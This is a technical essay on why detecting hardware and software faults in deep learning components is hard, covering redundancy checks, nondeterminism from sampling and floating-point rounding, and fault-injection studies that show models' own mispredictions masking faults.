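# Why it is hard to tell whether a deep learning output is fault-free when the system is random and makes mistakes of its own

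## What a fault-free output is and how conventional systems check for one

Fault detection is the part of safety engineering that deals with noticing when something in a running machine has stopped working properly. Railway signalling, fly-by-wire aircraft and power plant controls all depend on it. Engineers usually compare a component's output with the output a healthy component would have given, and treat a difference as a sign of a fault.

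Deep learning makes this method harder to apply. A deep learning component is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. Such networks detect pedestrians and read road signs in cars, and they produce the text of large language models. Comparing outputs is difficult because even a fault-free network can give different outputs for the same input and is sometimes wrong. In their 2023 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues call it "convoluted" to determine whether a result is fault-free when the component may take random numbers as input and has a non-negligible error rate of its own. They write that engineers expect fully deterministic and accurate results from other software.

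### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers use *item* to mean a hardware or software component with defined boundaries that they assess as a unit. Here the item consists of a trained network, the code that runs it and the chips it runs on. Its boundary includes a damaged file of weights but not mud on the camera lens.

The vocabulary for what goes wrong comes largely from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of an error. Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in a memory chip (the fault). This changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 (the error), and the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign (the failure).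 The chain can continue, because a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The misclassified sign, for example, is an external fault for the software that controls the brakes.

Many errors never reach the output. The program may overwrite the corrupted value before using it, or never use it, or redundancy in the system may compensate for it. A fault that leaves the final output unchanged is a *masked fault*. Faults can also lie dormant, like a bug in code for an image size that no camera has sent yet.

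Safety standards divide faults by origin. Random hardware faults have physical causes such as wear and occur at unpredictable times, according to the International Labour Organization's *ILO Encyclopaedia*. Systematic faults come from mistakes in specification and design, and they cause a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises. In a deep learning item, a systematic fault might be a compiler bug, a wrongly coded layer, or a configuration file that loads outdated weights. A random fault such as radiation damage usually affects one copy of an item at a time, while a bug is present in every copy. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, includes both kinds in the standard's scope.

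### Why a misprediction is something else

In machine learning "error" has another meaning, and Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, warn their readers about the clash. They list three errors in the machine learning sense, each of them a distance between two functions:

- Approximation error separates the function the developers want from the closest one that their chosen type of model can represent.
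- Estimation error is the further loss from having only a sample of possible inputs to train on.
- Optimization error arises because the training procedure may settle on a function that is not the best one available for that sample.

A network running on perfect hardware with bug-free code still has all three of these when it is deployed. A wrong output from a network that is working exactly as built is a *misprediction*. The network's *intrinsic error rate* is the share of its outputs that are mispredictions when no fault is present.

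However, *Safexplain*, a tool from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for running networks redundantly, counts a misprediction as one kind of fault, alongside random hardware faults. There is a decent case for this, since a car receives the wrong sign whether the cause is a misprediction or a hardware fault. Avižienis and colleagues also define failure by what a system is for, regardless of its written specification. If an output meets the specification but is still unacceptable, they place the fault in the specification. By that reasoning, one could trace every misprediction to a fault in the training data or in the statement of the task.

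The narrower usage, adopted here, is practical because the two problems need different repairs. Swapping a chip or reloading the weights fixes many faults but not a misprediction, because the network still computes the same function. The distinction is less clear during training. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that corrupted training data, or a random error in a graphics processor during training, can damage a network before deployment. Every copy then has the damage, which looks from the outside like an ordinary tendency to mispredict.

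### The conventional check

The standard way to catch a fault in operation is to run the computation twice, which engineers call dual modular redundancy. It goes like this:

1. Both copies receive exactly the same input. Two separate sensors will not do without extra work, because one may read 100 °C and the other 99.99 °C, so the copies first have to settle on a single reading.
2. Each copy computes its output within a fixed time window.
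3. A comparator lines up the two outputs and checks whether any bit differs.
4. If no bit differs, the system uses the output. If any bit does, the system assumes an error and takes a recovery action, such as repeating the computation or moving to a safe state.

With three copies (triple modular redundancy), a voter can select the majority answer and the system can keep running. In both versions, the comparison does not depend on what the output means, so the same circuit works for a brake pressure and a railway signal. This generality is much of the method's appeal.

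If the same fault affects both copies in the same way, their outputs match and the comparator detects no error. Identical copies are therefore good at catching physical damage, assuming that separate pieces of hardware fail independently, but they don't catch a design bug that the same input reliably triggers. Avižienis and colleagues write that catching such bugs requires copies with separate designs and implementations.

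### What the check takes for granted

Even with independent faults, a mismatch means "fault" and a match means "safe to use" only under two assumptions.

One is that healthy copies agree exactly, a property called *replica determinism*. Poledna's book *Fault-tolerant real-time systems* (1996) is about this property. *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems* (Poledna, Burns and colleagues, 2000) defines it as requiring fault-free copies to deliver identical outputs in an identical order within a specified time interval. Digital computers do not guarantee this automatically, and the paper's examples of how it fails involve no neural networks.

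In one example, two identical processors both run tasks 1 and 2, and the first processor also runs an unrelated task 3. Task 1 becomes ready while the first processor is still busy with task 3, so only the second processor starts it. Then task 2, which has higher priority, becomes ready. The first processor finishes task 3 and starts task 2 while the second is still completing task 1, so the two processors send the same two messages in opposite orders. Neither processor is faulty. Poledna and colleagues note that in a plant control system, a discrepancy like this could lead one processor to shut the plant down while the other keeps it going. It would then be "difficult, if not impossible" to decide whether a fault or ordinary nondeterminism had caused the disagreement.

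Engineers in this field responded by removing the nondeterminism and keeping the strict comparison. The processors could agree on every scheduling decision before acting on it, but on a common automotive network this took at least 400 microseconds for two copies. That was too slow for an application with up to 10,000 tasks to schedule per second, or one every 100 microseconds. Fixing the whole schedule in advance avoided the delay but made the system less flexible. Poledna and colleagues proposed a scheme with less overhead that gives every copy consistent versions of the messages, regardless of the order in which the tasks run. All of these methods assume that someone can find the sources of variation and control them.

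The other assumption is that a healthy copy's answer is acceptable. A match between two copies shows only that they did the same thing. In conventional systems, engineers make sure beforehand that the answer will be acceptable, by writing down what the system must do and verifying the design against it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives a typical example in its guide to IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, and when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Anyone who knows the position of the cover can work out the right output. If the specification is sound and the design meets it, a healthy copy's answer can be treated as correct.

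No comparable rule defines which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. As Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put it, the training examples specify the task only implicitly. Nobody can check in advance that the network will correctly classify every image it might receive.

### Two questions and four cases

Checking whether an output was computed as specified requires a different reference from checking whether it is right. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when engineers test for physical damage, they compare the results with a simulation or a trusted unit. When they look for development faults, the reference is generally the specification. For a road-sign reader, a trusted unit is another copy of the same network, so it can help show whether the output was computed as specified, but not whether the sign was read correctly.

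Each question has two possible answers, which gives four cases:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **No fault** | The camera sees a clean stop sign and the network reports "stop". | Snow hides part of a 30 km/h sign, and the network, running exactly as built, reports 80 km/h. |
| **Fault** | A flipped bit changes one weight slightly, and the network still reports "stop" for a stop sign. | A flipped bit changes an important weight, and the network reports "priority road" for a stop sign. |

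A *fault-free output* comes from a run that followed the item's specification, whether or not the output is right. Both outputs in the top row are fault-free, including the 80 km/h.

Suppose the network is fully deterministic and a second, healthy copy runs beside it. The two copies agree on the clean stop sign. They also agree on the snowy sign, because both misread it in the same way. The comparator correctly raises no alarm, since there is no fault, but the car still has the wrong speed limit. With the slightly altered weight, the result depends on what the engineers chose to compare. The reported signs match, but the internal scores probably differ in some bit, and comparing those would raise an alarm over a correct answer. The "priority road" reading is the only case that produces the result people want from a fault detector, an alarm about a wrong output caused by a fault. Even when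 a fault and a wrong output occur together, the fault may not be the cause. A damaged chip may be processing the snowy sign, which a healthy chip would also have misread.

Once the item is random, the output also loses much of its value as evidence about the run. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with a fault, $p_0(y)$ the probability that a healthy run gives output $y$, and $p_1(y)$ the probability that a faulty run gives it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a fault was present, given the output, is

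$$P(\text{fault} \mid y) = \frac{\pi\, p_1(y)}{\pi\, p_1(y) + (1-\pi)\, p_0(y)}.$$

For a deterministic item and a given input, $p_0$ is zero for every output except one. Any other output makes the formula equal 1, which matches the comparator's rule that one differing bit proves a fault. Now take a language model that describes road scenes and picks its words partly at random. Suppose, for illustration, that for a certain picture a healthy run answers "yield sign" one time in ten, that a fault occurs in one run in a million, and that the fault always produces "yield sign". Seeing "yield sign" then raises the probability of a fault from one in a million to about one in 100,000, so the output still almost certainly came from a healthy run. Whether a run was fault-free depends on what happened inside the machine, and the output of a random item is not always enough to determine that.

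### Integrity, and where deep learning breaks the check

These distinctions matter in certification because assessors have to judge an item's *integrity*, or how far people can rely on it to work correctly when needed. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word for the absence of improper alterations to a system, which is closer to its meaning in computer security.) IEC describes safety integrity as the likelihood that a safety function performs satisfactorily, and its standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and more rigorous engineering. The blade guard in the example above has to reach SIL 2, while critical railway signalling functions often have to reach SIL 4, according to Lundteigen and Rausand in *Concepts and Requirements*. Cars have their own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most stringent.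 At the highest levels, the tolerable rate of dangerous failure is orders of magnitude lower than the error rate of a classifier that machine learning engineers would call excellent.

Randomness breaks the assumption that healthy copies agree. Delseny and colleagues call learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", but much of that randomness belongs to training. A trained network can be deterministic, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note, unless its implementation uses random variables while it runs. Healthy copies can also differ because they add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. When engineers deliberately make copies different to guard against shared faults, the copies may have different training data and give different answers that are all fault-free. A bitwise comparator would report each of these differences as a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse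 Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* argues for judging such outputs by their meaning and allowing for variation among correct results.

A deep learning system makes some mistakes even when it has no fault, which breaks the assumption that a fault-free output is acceptable. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a separate standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", because a driver-assistance system can fail without any electronic or software failure, for instance in road conditions that its training did not cover. An engineer looking at a single misread sign often cannot tell which of the two standards applies, even though they are clearly separated on paper.

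## Where the randomness comes from

Fault-free copies of a deep learning system can disagree for three reasons. Training involves chance, so two networks with the same design come out different. Engineers sometimes feed random numbers into a network while it runs. The third reason, which has proved the hardest to control, is that computers round their results, so a sum can change slightly with the order in which the chip adds its terms.

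### Chance during training

Before training starts, a program sets the network's weights to random values. It then presents the training examples in a shuffled order, often with random changes such as mirroring a picture. Many designs also use *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely on particular combinations of them. These random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that computes its entire sequence from one starting number, the *seed*.

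Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness matters. They trained a small image classifier 100 times per source, changing that source's seed and holding everything else constant. Accuracy stayed around 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. But any two of the networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images, and this figure was almost the same whichever source varied. Even with every seed fixed, small rounding differences in cuDNN, a library of low-level neural network routines, still produced 10.5% disagreement.

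Their explanation is that training amplifies even tiny differences. They repeated a fully deterministic training run after changing one weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both ended up near 90%, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

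Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that changing a single weight early in training makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen saw a much slower decline. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes, the final networks varied almost as much as when it was present from the start. The two results may be compatible, because Kwok and colleagues made one change and then trained deterministically, while Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness until the end of training. Language models behave similarly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly as much spread between runs as varying both, although it used just five models per condition.

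This randomness is fairly harmless for fault detection because it ends when training ends, so two copies of the same weights file share its effects. It matters when engineers train the copies separately. A comparator checking classifiers like those of Summers and Dinneen against each other would report a mismatch on about one image in ten, even when neither has a fault.

### Random numbers at run time

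Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving it on gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The system runs the same input through the network several times, each time multiplying a layer's values $z$ by a new random mask $m$ of zeros and ones, so the layer passes on $z \odot m$. If the answers vary widely, the prediction is uncertain. Each pass is a random sample from an approximate distribution of predictions (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026), so the answers should differ even when the system has no fault. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) used this method to locate objects in 3D driving scenes, with 6 and 12 passes per scene. The passes placed their boxes differently, and a program had to work out which boxes belonged to the same object. The matching worked poorly in crowded scenes,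 and more passes did not help.

Language models use randomness to choose their words. A model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "stop" with a logit of 2 and "yield" with a logit of 1. At $T=1$, "stop" has a probability of 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the largest logit. This is called *greedy decoding*.

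Most modern inference engines (the software that runs a trained language model) draw the token in a slightly different way, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. They add random noise to each logit and take the largest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 from the seeded generator, and the resulting $g_i$ follow a Gumbel distribution. If the noise is −0.3 for "stop" and 0.9 for "yield", then at $T=1$ the totals are 1.7 and 1.9, so the program outputs "yield".

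This method, the Gumbel-max trick, gives exactly the probabilities in the first formula. With two tokens, the first wins whenever $g_2 - g_1 < (\ell_1 - \ell_2)/T$. The difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so this happens with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\ell_1-\ell_2)/T})$, the same 73% as before. The result also holds for larger vocabularies. The trick is useful here because all the randomness is in the $g_i$. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, and the choice of token then depends only on the logits.

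### Why one sampled answer cannot prove a fault

Without the seed, a single sampled output proves very little, because the earlier formula gives a fault probability below 1 for any output that a healthy run could have produced.

This is true even when the random generator is broken. If it gets stuck and returns the same $u$ for every token, all the $g_i$ are equal and the noise cancels out. The program then always picks the token with the largest logit, which is the most likely one, so nobody would find the output suspicious. The fault only becomes visible when someone asks the same question repeatedly and never gets a different answer.

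Nearly all long outputs are extremely improbable, so low probability alone is not strong evidence of a fault. For example, a 20-token answer in which every token had a 50% chance has a probability of about one in a million, and a healthy model routinely produces such answers. To judge whether an output indicates a fault, engineers need to know how much more likely it is with the fault than without it, and they rarely know this for faults they have not yet seen.

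A single output token can sometimes reveal a fault. Sampling programs often exclude unlikely tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, for instance keeping only the $k$ highest. An excluded token has zero probability, so if it appears, the run did not follow its specification, unless the token was so close to the cutoff that rounding moved it across. Many faults, however, don't produce excluded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in the AI company Anthropic's service that systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went undetected for weeks, even though some English prompts were getting Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

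### How rounding turns server load into different text

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so one would expect it to be repeatable. In practice it often isn't, because of the way computers store fractions. A floating-point number has a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The common double-precision format keeps about 16 decimal digits, so around $10^{20}$ the gap between neighbouring numbers is 16,384. Grouping the same three numbers in two ways then gives two different answers:

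$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 10^{20} - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1$$

On the first line, 0.1 is far too small to move $10^{20}$ to the next available number, so rounding removes it. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. In another example from the article, a program adds the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. Language models usually run in less precise formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits.

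Many people assumed that the order of additions varies because thousands of cores on a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. He argues that this is the wrong explanation for language models. Computing a token normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives the same bits every time. What changes the order is the number of other people using the server:

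1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and processes them together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is.
2. The batch size affects how each *kernel* (a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) divides its work. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small one some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results.
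3. The new grouping rounds differently and changes the last digits of the logits.
4. This usually has no effect on the text. But when the top two tokens are nearly tied, the other one can come out ahead.
5. The model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so one changed token can change everything after it.

The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers. But a single user can't see or control the other requests, so the same request can get different outputs. Poledna and colleagues described much the same effect decades earlier, in an example where an unrelated third task on one processor changed the order of that processor's messages.

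He measured the effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, and the difference can arise without anything breaking. All 80 distinct completions are fault-free if the specification covers only the weights and the mathematical operations, but at most one is if the specification also fixes the order of every addition.

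A flip is rare for any one token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference and found that 0.3–1.3% of tokens changed, counting only up to the first difference. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three candidates. But the chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the answer. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of flipping, 63% of 200-token answers would contain at least one flip. Consistent with this, *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that checking four tokens at once instead of one changed 90 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens, while running the same computation again changed none of 60.

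### Engineering the randomness away

Engineers can remove this randomness, as designers of conventional redundant systems did. They can freeze the weights, which eliminates variation from training, and switch off dropout at run time. They can still sample at a nonzero temperature if they fix the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, from the group behind the inference engine SGLang, describes a version of this in which each request can have its own seed. The same input and seed then always give the same noise, so someone else can replay the run if the seed is shared.

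Preventing rounding differences between runs requires *batch-invariant kernels*, which add up the terms of each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. To sum 1,000 stored entries, an ordinary kernel using four cores gives each core 250. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the entries into pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's Feynman completions were identical.

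Batch-invariant kernels are slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch. In He's test, 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard version of the engine vLLM and 55 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, which fell to 42 after He improved one of them. LMSYS cut the average slowdown to about 34% but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication was 63% slower than the standard one, and that a single request that needed determinism reduced the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on larger models spread over several GPUs and found that each token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as usual.

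Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises because the engine chooses kernels according to the batch. They fixed only the choice of kernel, which reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant without changing the kernels, and adds 5.4–6.9% overhead.

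Chu and colleagues run the ordinary kernels and recompute a token only when the top two logits are close. On one 8-billion-weight model, they recomputed about 19% of tokens, and every output in their tests became repeatable. On a reasoning model, they recomputed about half. The method gives a weaker guarantee than fixing the arithmetic, because they chose the threshold for "close" by testing, and the method would miss a change in the top token if the gap between the logits were above that threshold.

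The problem is also smaller for a vision network in a car. The network processes frames from the car's own cameras, so engineers can fix the batch size from the start.

When runs are repeatable, the conventional check works again, and a single differing bit proves a fault. He also warns engineers not to dismiss small numerical differences when debugging just because the model is random, since a real bug can cause them too.

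### Repeatable systems that still disagree

Two deterministic systems running the same model may give different outputs, even though each repeats its own. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five inference engines and a reference implementation, with greedy decoding, a batch size of one and the same type of GPU. Most configurations gave exactly the same score with all twelve seeds, but one reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% between engines.

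Rounding explains only part of that gap. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings, such as how an engine adjusts the logits before choosing a token. These causes are separate matters for fault detection, because an item has a configuration fault if its engine uses a setting other than the one specified, while drift can occur in an engine that is working as specified.

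Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, isolated the drift by changing only one kernel in the set-up. Both versions of the kernel multiply matrices of 8-bit integers. With the smaller of two models, each version reproduced its own text bit for bit after a restart. Yet the two versions' complete outputs never matched in comparisons of 8, 16 and 64 prompts.

Integer sums are exact in any order, so the additions could not be the cause. Chen traced the difference to the next step, where the kernel multiplies the sum by scale factors and rounds the result. Restricting the scale factors to powers of two made the kernels agree. The kernels' outputs differed by at most one bfloat16 step in any one layer, but that changed the preferred token at 4.7% of positions when both versions received identical text, mostly where the top two logits were close. A bitwise comparison of the two kernels would have raised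 a false alarm on every prompt.

Engineers cannot tell from the source code which kernels will give the same output under different settings. Xin and colleagues found that two settings of one attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 probabilities, while 18 settings of another kernel agreed exactly. They conclude that engineers can only find out by measuring, and the answer changes with the model and the hardware.

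Changing the chip adds more variation. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) ran five models on two generations of Nvidia GPU and one AMD GPU, using 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems. Averaged over the three chips, bfloat16 runs changed 8–17% of the answers compared with a 32-bit run on one of the Nvidia chips. They found that most kernels calculate internally in 32 bits but lose digits when they store a result in 16 bits for the next kernel. This fits He's account. A different order of addition changes the last digits of a 32-bit sum, and storing the sum in 16 bits either removes the difference or enlarges it to a full 16-bit step.

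Zhu and colleagues therefore reduced the rounding error rather than force every chip to add in the same order. With full 32-bit computation, about 0.01% of answers changed, but each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Their own method, which stores extra digits only where they matter most, changed at most 0.1% of answers and added 70–120% to the time per token. With either method, the final answers almost always agree across chips, but the bits are not guaranteed to match. That is enough for many users, but a comparator that checks every bit still needs both copies to run on the same type of chip with the same kernels.

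None of these techniques corrects the model's own mistakes. A fully deterministic network still misreads the snow-covered sign, in the same way every time. Zhu and colleagues treat accuracy as separate from reproducibility, and their method did not systematically change accuracy.

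## How a model's own mistakes hide faults

Even when every run is repeatable, a wrong output is weak evidence of a fault, because fault-free networks also make mistakes and most faults don't change the output.

### What a flipped bit usually does

*Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sources of wrong answers in 30 image classifiers. Twelve sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, thirteen used the smaller CIFAR-100 set, and five read German traffic signs. The researchers first ran each network without faults on 10,000 images. Then they flipped one random bit in the output of a randomly chosen layer and checked whether the network's answer changed. They did this 3,000 times per network on images it had classified correctly and 3,000 times on images it had got wrong.

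Without faults, the networks were wrong on 20–31% of the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images and on 1–2.4% of the traffic signs. Nearly all the faults were masked, leaving the answer unchanged in 96–99% of runs. Other studies of vision networks found similar results. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists estimates of how often a transient fault reaches the output, ranging from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

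Faults can disappear inside a network partly because it discards many intermediate values. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region, and a common function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017), Li, Hari and colleagues found that these two steps removed about 84% of the faults they injected into one classifier before the faults reached its last layer. Few of the remaining faults changed the final ranking of classes.

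The effect of a bit flip also depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of the 32-bit number 0.2 changes it by about 0.000000015. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which a flip in the highest exponent bit turned a number close to 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. For two families of language model, flips in this bit silently corrupted the output up to about 24% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the low bits.

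Vulnerability figures depend a lot on how researchers inject the faults. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that larger networks are more vulnerable. That study gave every bit except the highest exponent bit a fixed chance of flipping, so larger networks received more faults. Chai and colleagues compared models with the same number of faults per run and found that larger models of the same design went wrong less often.

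### What a wrong answer is worth as evidence

The figures from Laskar and colleagues are enough to calculate how much a wrong answer should raise the suspicion of a fault. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy without faults, and $m$ the share of faults that leave a correct answer unchanged. A healthy run is wrong with probability $1-a$. A run with a fault can be wrong because the network would have misread the image anyway, or because the fault spoiled a correct answer:

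$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fault}) \approx (1-a) + a(1-m)$$

This is a slight overestimate, since a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into the right one. Dividing by $1-a$ gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a wrong answer is with a fault as without:

$$L \approx 1 + \frac{a(1-m)}{1-a}$$

For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, $a$ is 74.76% and $m$ is 98.33% on ImageNet. The model is wrong 25.24% of the time without a fault and about 26.49% of the time with one, so $L$ is 1.05.

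| Network and images | Accuracy without faults | Correct answers unchanged by a fault | Wrong without a fault | Wrong with a fault | Ratio $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.76% | 98.33% | 25.24% | 26.49% | 1.05 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 71.18% | 96.57% | 28.82% | 31.26% | 1.08 |
| ResNet101, traffic signs | 98.55% | 99.26% | 1.45% | 2.18% | 1.5 |
| ResNet34, traffic signs | 98.98% | 98.43% | 1.02% | 2.57% | 2.5 |

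By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after a wrong answer are the earlier odds multiplied by $L$. If one run in a million has a fault, a wrong answer from ResNet50 raises that to 1.05 in a million, and a wrong answer from the ResNet101 sign reader raises it to 1.5 in a million. Across all 25 ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks, $L$ is between 1.02 and 1.08. The traffic-sign ratios are higher but less certain. Only 22 of the 3,000 faults changed a correct answer from the ResNet101 sign reader, so with sampling error alone, its ratio could be from about 1.3 to 1.7.

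A wrong answer is stronger evidence of a fault when the network is more accurate, because $1-a$ is in the denominator. But if one run in a million has a fault and 1% of faults spoil the answer, faults cause only one wrong answer in 100 million runs. The network's own error rate would have to be lower than that for a fault to be the likelier explanation.

An engineer can learn just as little from a right answer, because ResNet50 with a fault still gives the right answer at least 98% as often as it does without one. The calculation also requires knowing whether the answer is right. Testers can check this against image labels, but a car on the road usually has no labels to check against.

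### Language models and generated video

The ratios for language models are similar. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), Huang, Di and Li flipped one bit per run in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, using 13 sets of test questions. The ratio was highest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where a computation fault while the model was producing its first token lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. This makes a wrong answer 1.26 times as likely. On MMMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, the models were right only 44% of the time even without faults, and no type of fault made wrong answers more than about 1% more likely. Huang and colleagues conclude that noise dominates such measurements unless the model is already good at the task.

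In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act through software tools. They flipped two bits in one weight and left them flipped for the whole task. On HomeBench, a test of smart-home commands, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, which means its error rate rose by a factor of 1.17.

Some of the faulty runs were easy to spot because the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. In others, the model wrote fluently and issued a valid command with the wrong number. Agents can also mask faults in ways that a single answer cannot. On a test with several steps, the same model still completed the task in 24% of the faulty runs that contained a malformed tool call, sometimes by checking an action's result and issuing a corrected call.

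Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the instructions running on the GPU, which let them observe crashes that studies of faults in weights and layer outputs mostly miss. With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs on six small language models went wrong. Most of these runs crashed, often because a corrupted address pointed to memory the program was not allowed to use. A crash is obvious however inaccurate the model is, so the model's own mistakes can hide only the faults that let the program finish.

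In generated video, it is often unclear what counts as a wrong output. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, injected more than 300,000 faults into three models and found that average scores fell by only 0.3–3.7%. They then classified 300 of the videos by how much each differed from its fault-free version. Brief computation faults caused a substantial change or severe distortion in 7% of cases, and lasting memory faults did so in 28%. In one video, the fault altered the paving in a street scene and added a tree, which a viewer who had not seen the fault-free version would have no reason to suspect.

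In all these experiments, the researchers could run the same inputs without the fault. Huang and colleagues switched off random sampling to make the two runs comparable. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that when a driving system violates a safety rule after an injected sensor fault, it might have done so without the fault too. An engineer investigating a wrong output from a system in service often has no second run to compare it with.

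### Whether faults cause worse mistakes

Laskar and colleagues nevertheless argue that networks in safety-critical systems need protection from hardware faults, because the mistakes that faults cause are more dangerous than the network's own. They grouped the image classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Mistaking a bus for an albatross is safety-critical, but mistaking it for a cab is not, because the car should brake for both. When a fault changed the output, the change was safety-critical in 37% of cases on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet, which is 2.3 and 4.1 times the share among ordinary mispredictions. The researchers explain that a network's own mistakes tend to be between similar classes, while a flipped bit can change a number so much that the network may output almost any class.

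This compares the make-up of two groups of errors, one far larger than the other. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, an average of about 6% of ordinary mispredictions are safety-critical, which is 1.6% of all outputs. If every run had a fault, the faults would change 1.67% of outputs, and 26% of those changes, or 0.43% of all outputs, would be safety-critical. The network's own mistakes would still cause nearly four times as many safety-critical outputs as the faults. With one fault per million runs, they would cause nearly four million times as many.

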